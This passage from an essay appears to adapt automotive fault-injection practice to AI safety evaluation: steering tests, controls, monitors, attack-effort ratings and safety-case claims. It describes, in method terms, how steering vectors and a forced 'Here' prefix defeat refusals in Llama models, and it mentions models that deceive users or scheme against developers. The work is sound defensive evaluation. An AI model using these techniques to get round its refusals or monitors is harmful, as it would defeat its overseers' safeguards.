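The convention of specifying a test before seeing its results carries over, and evaluators probably need it more than engineers do because they have more choices. In a 32-layer model, ten strengths and five candidate vectors make 1,600 possible steering tests. An evaluator who runs them all and reports only the worst result can make most models look dangerous, and a developer can make the same models look safe by choosing a weak setting. In the Gemma model in which Jiang and colleagues planted a weakness, the harmful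 direction worked at only one layer. Evaluators should therefore record the layers, tokens, budget, prompts and method of choosing the perturbation before seeing any results.

Nobody knows yet where to look for weaknesses in neural activations, so a test plan fixed too early would miss most of them. Piper and colleagues found their AUTOSAR bug by following a hunch, but they worked out what each run should produce beforehand. An evaluator can similarly explore freely on one set of prompts, then choose her final settings and run the test once on prompts she hasn't used.

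### Baselines and matched controls

The convention of running a fault-free baseline also carries over. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so two undisturbed runs can differ. Always taking the most likely token removes most of this variation, but hardware can still cause small differences. Geissler and colleagues noticed that the number of overflow errors in their image classifiers varied slightly with the type of processor and the number of images processed at once. An evaluator should therefore repeat the baseline several times on the hardware she uses for the test.

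An evaluator who steers a model away from "this is a test" also needs a matched control. She wants to attribute the change in behaviour to the vector's meaning, so she has to show that other vectors of the same size have less effect. An engineer who flips a bit can often do without such a control, because the aim is only to learn what the flip does.

It also helps to measure what else the perturbation damaged. *TamperBench* scores each model on general knowledge as well as harmful requests, so readers can tell a model that has lost its safeguards from one that can barely answer anything.

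The choice of control is the weak point, because an evaluator can get a striking result by choosing a control that has little effect, such as random directions. Evaluators can guard against this by running several kinds of control and reporting only how much the result exceeds that of the strongest one.

If the model never fails, the perturbation may have been too weak to have any effect. The tester then needs a model that should fail, such as one with a planted weakness, to show that the test can detect weaknesses.

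### Resolving every failure

When an automotive engineer finds a dangerous fault, she fixes it or explains why it is acceptable, for instance because it can't occur. Evaluators should accept the same duty, because otherwise they can dismiss every awkward result as an artefact of the method.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, seem to offer an easy way out. They prove that a steered state almost never matches the state that any prompt produces. In symbols, for any two different prompts x and x′,

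Pr(h(x) + λv = h(x′)) = 0

where h is the model's activation at some layer and token, v is the steering vector, λ sets its strength, and the probability is over the random weights from which training starts. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, and each produces one point in a continuous space. Almost all of that space is therefore empty, and a steering vector will almost certainly land in the empty part. Even if someone chooses v so that it hits another prompt's state exactly, the two sequences almost surely separate at the next token.

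They also looked for prompts with matching activations in three small models. One method tries every token in the vocabulary, position by position, until the activations agree. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they instead took the token with the closest activations at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally.

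The theorem is correct but proves too little for this purpose. It applies just as well to a random nudge a millionth of the length of the activation vector, so an evaluator who accepted "no prompt produces exactly this state" as an excuse would have to dismiss every perturbation test ever run. What matters is whether some prompt produces a state that leads to the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come to steered states. (The proof also treats activations as continuous, while computers round them. The team tried one heavily rounded model and still found no match.)

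Their own experiments show that the same behaviour can have more than one route. Showing a model 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt began to break down its refusals, but moved its activations further from the steered ones. In another experiment, they forced answers to begin with the word "Here":

| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4% | 93% | 99% |
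| The same model, trained to resist changes to its activations | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The figures show how often the model did not refuse, out of 572 harmful requests. The team identified refusals by searching for set phrases, so the percentages are rough. In the first row, an evaluator who dismissed the steering result as unreachable by any prompt would have missed a weakness that a single word could exploit. In the second row, she might have been right, but one simple attack failing is poor evidence that every prompt would fail.

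The best way to confirm a failure found by altering activations is to find an input that produces the same failure. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), steering revealed substantial gender bias in most of the models tested on credit scoring and judicial decisions, where a standard test that varied the inputs often found little. A different test, which put masculine or feminine names into the inputs, then exposed the bias without changing the activations.

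A search can produce thousands of harmful perturbations, too many for a developer to investigate individually. Every model fails at a large enough budget, so a rule that allowed no failures would block every release. The evaluator can reduce the work by setting the budget in advance and grouping failures that share a direction or a layer. If she can neither fix a group of failures nor find an input that triggers it, she should list it as unresolved, much as NASA listed its concerns about a second pedal fault separately from its findings.

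### Rating attacks by effort

The smart-card method translates well. An evaluator with access to a model's weights is in the same position as a laboratory with open samples. She should calculate the effort of an attack twice, once for an attacker who can only send prompts and once for an attacker who has the weights, including the effort of getting them. Getting the weights takes almost no effort if the developer has published them, but may take a great deal if they are on a well-guarded server. Mishra and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks report success through prompts and success through the model's internals separately.

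Separating identification from exploitation also makes sense for attacks on activations. Finding a steering vector that switches off refusals may take an expert days, but anyone with the weights can reuse it in minutes. A prompt that works can spread even faster because its users don't need access to the weights.

ENISA's point tables would be harder to adapt because they come from years of shared experience with chips, and nobody has a comparable record for language models. For now, evaluators would do better to report the hours of work, passes through the model, number of training examples, and access required, without converting them to points.

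Effort ratings have a more basic limit, which is that they assume an attacker. A model that deceives its users on its own initiative doesn't need one, and a perturbation that took a month to find could resemble a state that ordinary conversations produce every day. Effort ratings are therefore useful for assessing deliberate misuse but of little use for assessing accidents.

### Testing a safety mechanism against its expected reaction

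When the safeguard is a separate program, evaluators can check for an expected reaction, as Piper and colleagues did. For example, a second model might monitor every answer and block instructions for making weapons. The evaluator can steer the main model into complying with a request for such instructions, then check that the monitor blocks the answer, under the right category, before the user sees it.

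The test is much less informative when the safeguard is trained into the model's own weights, as the habit of refusing is. If a perturbation makes the model comply, the safeguard may have failed to act on a dangerous request, or the perturbation may have changed how the model interpreted the request. Evaluators can't reliably disturb the part of a network that processes a request without also disturbing the part that refuses it, whereas an engineer can break one processor core and leave the comparator intact.

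In earlier work, a single direction in the activations switched refusal on and off in several chat models, so some researchers would say that refusal is a mechanism with a known location. An evaluator can write "the model refuses" as the expected reaction and count how often that happens, but she can't test the refusal direction on its own because the weights that write to it and read from it also have other functions.

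A separate monitor may not be fully independent of the main model. It receives the perturbed values if it reads the main model's activations, and it may share the main model's weaknesses if both were built from the same original model. Similarly, two identical controllers would both report 2 km/h if the same overflow wrapped the speed value around to 2.

### Random sampling

Random sampling carries over in part. It suits engineers worried about bit flips, and it provides a control for optimised attacks. But results from the dissociated models showed that it can't estimate what an optimised attack would achieve.

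Engineers don't rely on random faults alone. DriveFI searched for the worst moments in a drive to inject a fault, and many other tools do something similar. But there is no settled way to judge such searches. Benkendorf, Ganahl and Munaro (2025), in *An ISO 26262-Derived Evaluation Methodology for Automated Fault Injection Test Case Generators*, write that published evaluations can't be compared directly because the experiments often can't be reproduced and each commonly uses its own metrics. AI evaluators can borrow the idea of searching for critical faults, but engineering doesn't yet have a standard for how thorough the search should be.

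Sampling is more useful if the evaluator draws the prompts at random instead of the perturbations. She could pick 299 requests randomly from a large list and run the same optimised search on each. If none succeeded, she could say with 95% confidence that this search, at this budget, would break the model on fewer than 1% of the requests on the list, although a better search might break it on more of them.

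### Coverage weighted by failure rate

ISO 26262 weights each fault by how often it occurs. Activation perturbations have no natural rate, because nobody adds vectors to a model's activations in normal service. Without rates, an evaluator could count every site equally, but the result would depend on how she listed the sites. For example, a model might fail only when someone disturbs the last token of a 200-token prompt. One site in 200 would be dangerous, so the model would score 99.5%, above the single-point fault target for ASIL D, even though disturbing the last token would make it fail on every such prompt.

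A developer could try to estimate a rate by recording activations in real use and counting how often they come close to a state that failed in testing. If this happened in 3 out of 10 million requests, the rate would be 0.3 per million. This would be similar to the count of corrupted values that Daniels and his colleagues had from aircraft in service. The method is worth using for known weaknesses, but it wouldn't cover states that no test had found, and the rate would jump as soon as someone published a jailbreak. So the convention doesn't carry over at present, except where the perturbation imitates a hardware fault whose rate engineers already know.

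### One fault at a time

Most hardware campaigns inject a single fault per run, since two independent faults seldom occur together. But an unusual prompt disturbs many activations at once. In a 32-layer model of width 4,096, changing the 100th token of a 200-token prompt alters nearly every activation at that token and the 100 after it, about 13 million numbers.

Testing one change at a time still has a good mathematical justification. One backward pass through the network gives the effect of a tiny change at every site. Because the effects of tiny changes add up, an evaluator could then calculate the effect of any combination of them.

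Prompts cause large changes in activations, and the effects of these changes interact. Suppose a model refuses a request if it detects either a dangerous substance or a malicious purpose. When a request contains both, suppressing one still leaves the other to trigger a refusal, so the model complies only if both are suppressed. An evaluator who changed one thing at a time would find no weakness, like the engineer who breaks a comparator and sees the car drive normally. Single changes are still useful for tracing the cause of a known failure.

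### Overstress as a safety margin

The safety factor doesn't carry over, because prompts have no place on the scale of perturbation budgets.

The results so far suggest that no single scale would fit both attacks on inputs and attacks on activations. The Llama model trained to resist changes to its activations withstood the "Here" attack completely but failed under steering. Roughly the reverse was true of Llama-3-8B-RR, which withstood changes to its activations but not the attacks that Che and colleagues tried, one of the most effective of which used only prompts. The tests differed in strength, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) makes the same point about older networks, which may tolerate some internal faults but still fail when someone slightly changes the input.

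A safety margin can be an empirical rule rather than a logical guarantee. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning matched or beat an unfamiliar prompt attack on 60 of their 65 models, and engineers use many empirical rules with a worse record. Evaluators could reasonably try to work out, from enough models, how much resistance to tampering usually goes with a given resistance to prompts. But the 65 models were all versions of a single model, and activation attacks did less well than fine-tuning. Until someone has done this work on many kinds of model, calling a budget of 6% a "safety factor" would give readers false confidence.

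### A test plan for a 32-layer model

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether small errors in a model's activations could make it help someone build a weapon. The model has 32 layers of width 4,096, and her prompt has 200 tokens. That makes 32 × 4,096 × 200 = 26,214,400 activation sites, counting only the output of each layer. Her plan for random injections might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
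|---|---|
| Location | One activation, drawn evenly from the 26,214,400 sites |
| Type | Add or subtract, at random, 6% of the typical length of a vector at that layer |
| Timing | Once, while the model reads the prompt; no further changes during the answer |
| Workload | One 200-token request for weapon instructions, with the model always choosing the most likely token |
| Expected reaction | The model refuses; if it complies, a separate monitor blocks the answer before the user sees it |
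| Control | Ten runs without a change, and the same injections on a harmless 200-token prompt, which the model should answer and the monitor should not block |
| Sample size | 299, or 473 if she wants to allow for one failure |

A change of 0.06 is large for a vector of 4,096 numbers with length 1, because it is nearly four times the size of a typical entry, which is about 1/64. An error of this kind can also outlast the injection, because the model keeps a record of the prompt and uses it to generate every token of the answer.

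If none of the 299 injections causes a harmful answer to reach the user, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the possible changes of this type would cause a failure on this prompt. That result would be informative about random disturbances of this size.

But 1% of 26.2 million sites is about 262,000 sites that could still be dangerous. If the model failed at every site on the last token, the evaluator would still have a 22% chance of seeing 299 clean runs. To lower the limit from one in a hundred to one in a million, she would need about 3 million runs. Testing every site with both signs would take about 52 million runs, or 20 months at one run per second. That would cover only changes to one site at a time, and there are about 340 trillion pairs of sites.

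Random testing is even less likely to find an optimised attack. Suppose, under the gradient approximation from the first section, that a change spread over all the sites in the worst possible direction is just big enough to make the model comply. A random change of the same total size typically has 1/5,120 of that effect, because 5,120 is the square root of the number of sites, 26,214,400. Making a change of that size at a single random site does little better. The squares of the single-site effects add up to the square of the optimised effect, so at most 100 sites can have a tenth of the optimised effect or more. The chance that 299 random draws include any of those 100 is about 0.1%. The evaluator would almost certainly see a perfect score on a model that an attacker could break with a change of the same size.

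The clean runs may also not have tested the monitor. If the model refused all 299 times, the monitor never had a harmful answer to block. To test it, the evaluator first has to make the model comply with many different requests, for instance by steering it away from refusing. If the monitor then blocks the answers to 299 requests drawn at random from a list, she can claim that it catches at least 99% of the harmful answers this kind of steering produces on that list.

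She should therefore add an optimised search as a separate part of the plan. Running one at each of the 32 layers, with 600 steps each as in the experiments of Che and colleagues, would take 19,200 forward passes and as many backward passes for one prompt. Random vectors of the same length would serve as controls. A failure would prove that a weakness exists within the budget. If the search found no failures, the strength of that evidence would depend on how good the search was at finding them.

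Finally, all of this concerns one prompt. The evaluator could instead draw a new prompt from a list of 1,000 for each random injection, and 299 clean runs would bound the average failure rate over the list at 1%. The average could still be 1% if every injection succeeded on ten prompts and none succeeded on the other 990.

### How to word the claim in a safety case

A developer who uses such results in a safety case has to say which claims they support. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual parts of a safety case. Arguments connect evidence to claims about the system or the world. Side-claims state what an argument assumes, and "defeaters" are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. One common step, called substitution, turns a claim about one thing into a claim about something similar. Using a perturbed activation to stand in for an untried prompt is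 a substitution, so the developer has to explain and defend how the two are similar.

Safety engineers have disagreed about how much assurance a fault injection campaign provides when it finds no problems. In *Safety Cases*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Paul Stachour (2014) asked whether his team had identified and injected the right faults, and repeatedly answered "we think we did". He claimed only that injecting faults and documenting the results can increase confidence in a product and reduce its builders' confirmation bias. Ladkin (2014) replied that a well-designed campaign could well be part of the case for safety, but that a result of "no problems found" needs a further argument that the campaign was "in some sense complete".

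For the plan above, that further argument is available only for a narrow claim. The developer could write:

> With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of single-activation changes of the stated size cause this version of the model, with its monitor, to give the user a harmful answer to the stated prompt.

Here "complete" means that every site on the list had an equal chance of selection, and the tester can demonstrate this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls claims that hold only under specific conditions "constraint-based". A reviewer can check such claims, though they are less impressive than "the model is robust to internal perturbations".

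Getting from there to "users can't obtain harmful answers" takes much more. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, set out four things that a developer must show about test evidence for a trained network:

- The tests can find the faults that matter.
- The sample represents the inputs the system will receive.
- A good score on the test goes with good performance in use.
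- The results extend to inputs nobody tested, including those that cause trouble for unknown reasons.

They applied these to a method that uses the network's hidden layers to search small regions around an image exhaustively. The method did well at finding faults because it had a written fault model and missed nothing within a region. But the result depended heavily on the tester's starting images, and it was unclear how the size of the regions related to safety on the road. The 299 injections are weaker evidence than an exhaustive search and have the same gap, so they can't support the broad claim either.

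Reviewers should look for gaps in a safety argument one by one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications and unresolved defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters for every step, and criticised each other's lists. For an activation test, the list would include a search that stopped too early, a layer nobody tried, a monitor that was never given anything to block, and a later version of the model with different weights.

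### Proposals to require such tests

ISO/IEC TR 5469 encourages fault injection but does not require it. European rules come closest to requiring internal tests for general-purpose AI, but they mostly concern access.

The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including its activations and gradients where appropriate. It also calls for testing safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking. Changes to activations would fit that description, but the code does not list them. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

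The Commission can also evaluate models itself. A regulation on how it does so entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows the Commission to request internal access, source code and model weights if the access suits the aims of the evaluation. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft also mentioned access to "inspect and modify". An expert with the weights can run any of the activation attacks described above, so the Commission could order such a test without another change in the law, but the right of access does not oblige anyone to run one.

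Researchers have proposed more than regulators have. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside assessors need access to more than prompts and answers, which can miss a model's vulnerabilities. Che and colleagues propose making tampering attacks a regular part of evaluations, and *TamperBench* offers standard protocols for them. Anthropic already publishes steering results for its own models, but it chooses the vectors, strengths and controls itself and has changed them between models. Before requiring activation tests, a regulator would have to specify these choices, because a developer could otherwise satisfy a requirement to "perturb the activations" with 299 random injections.
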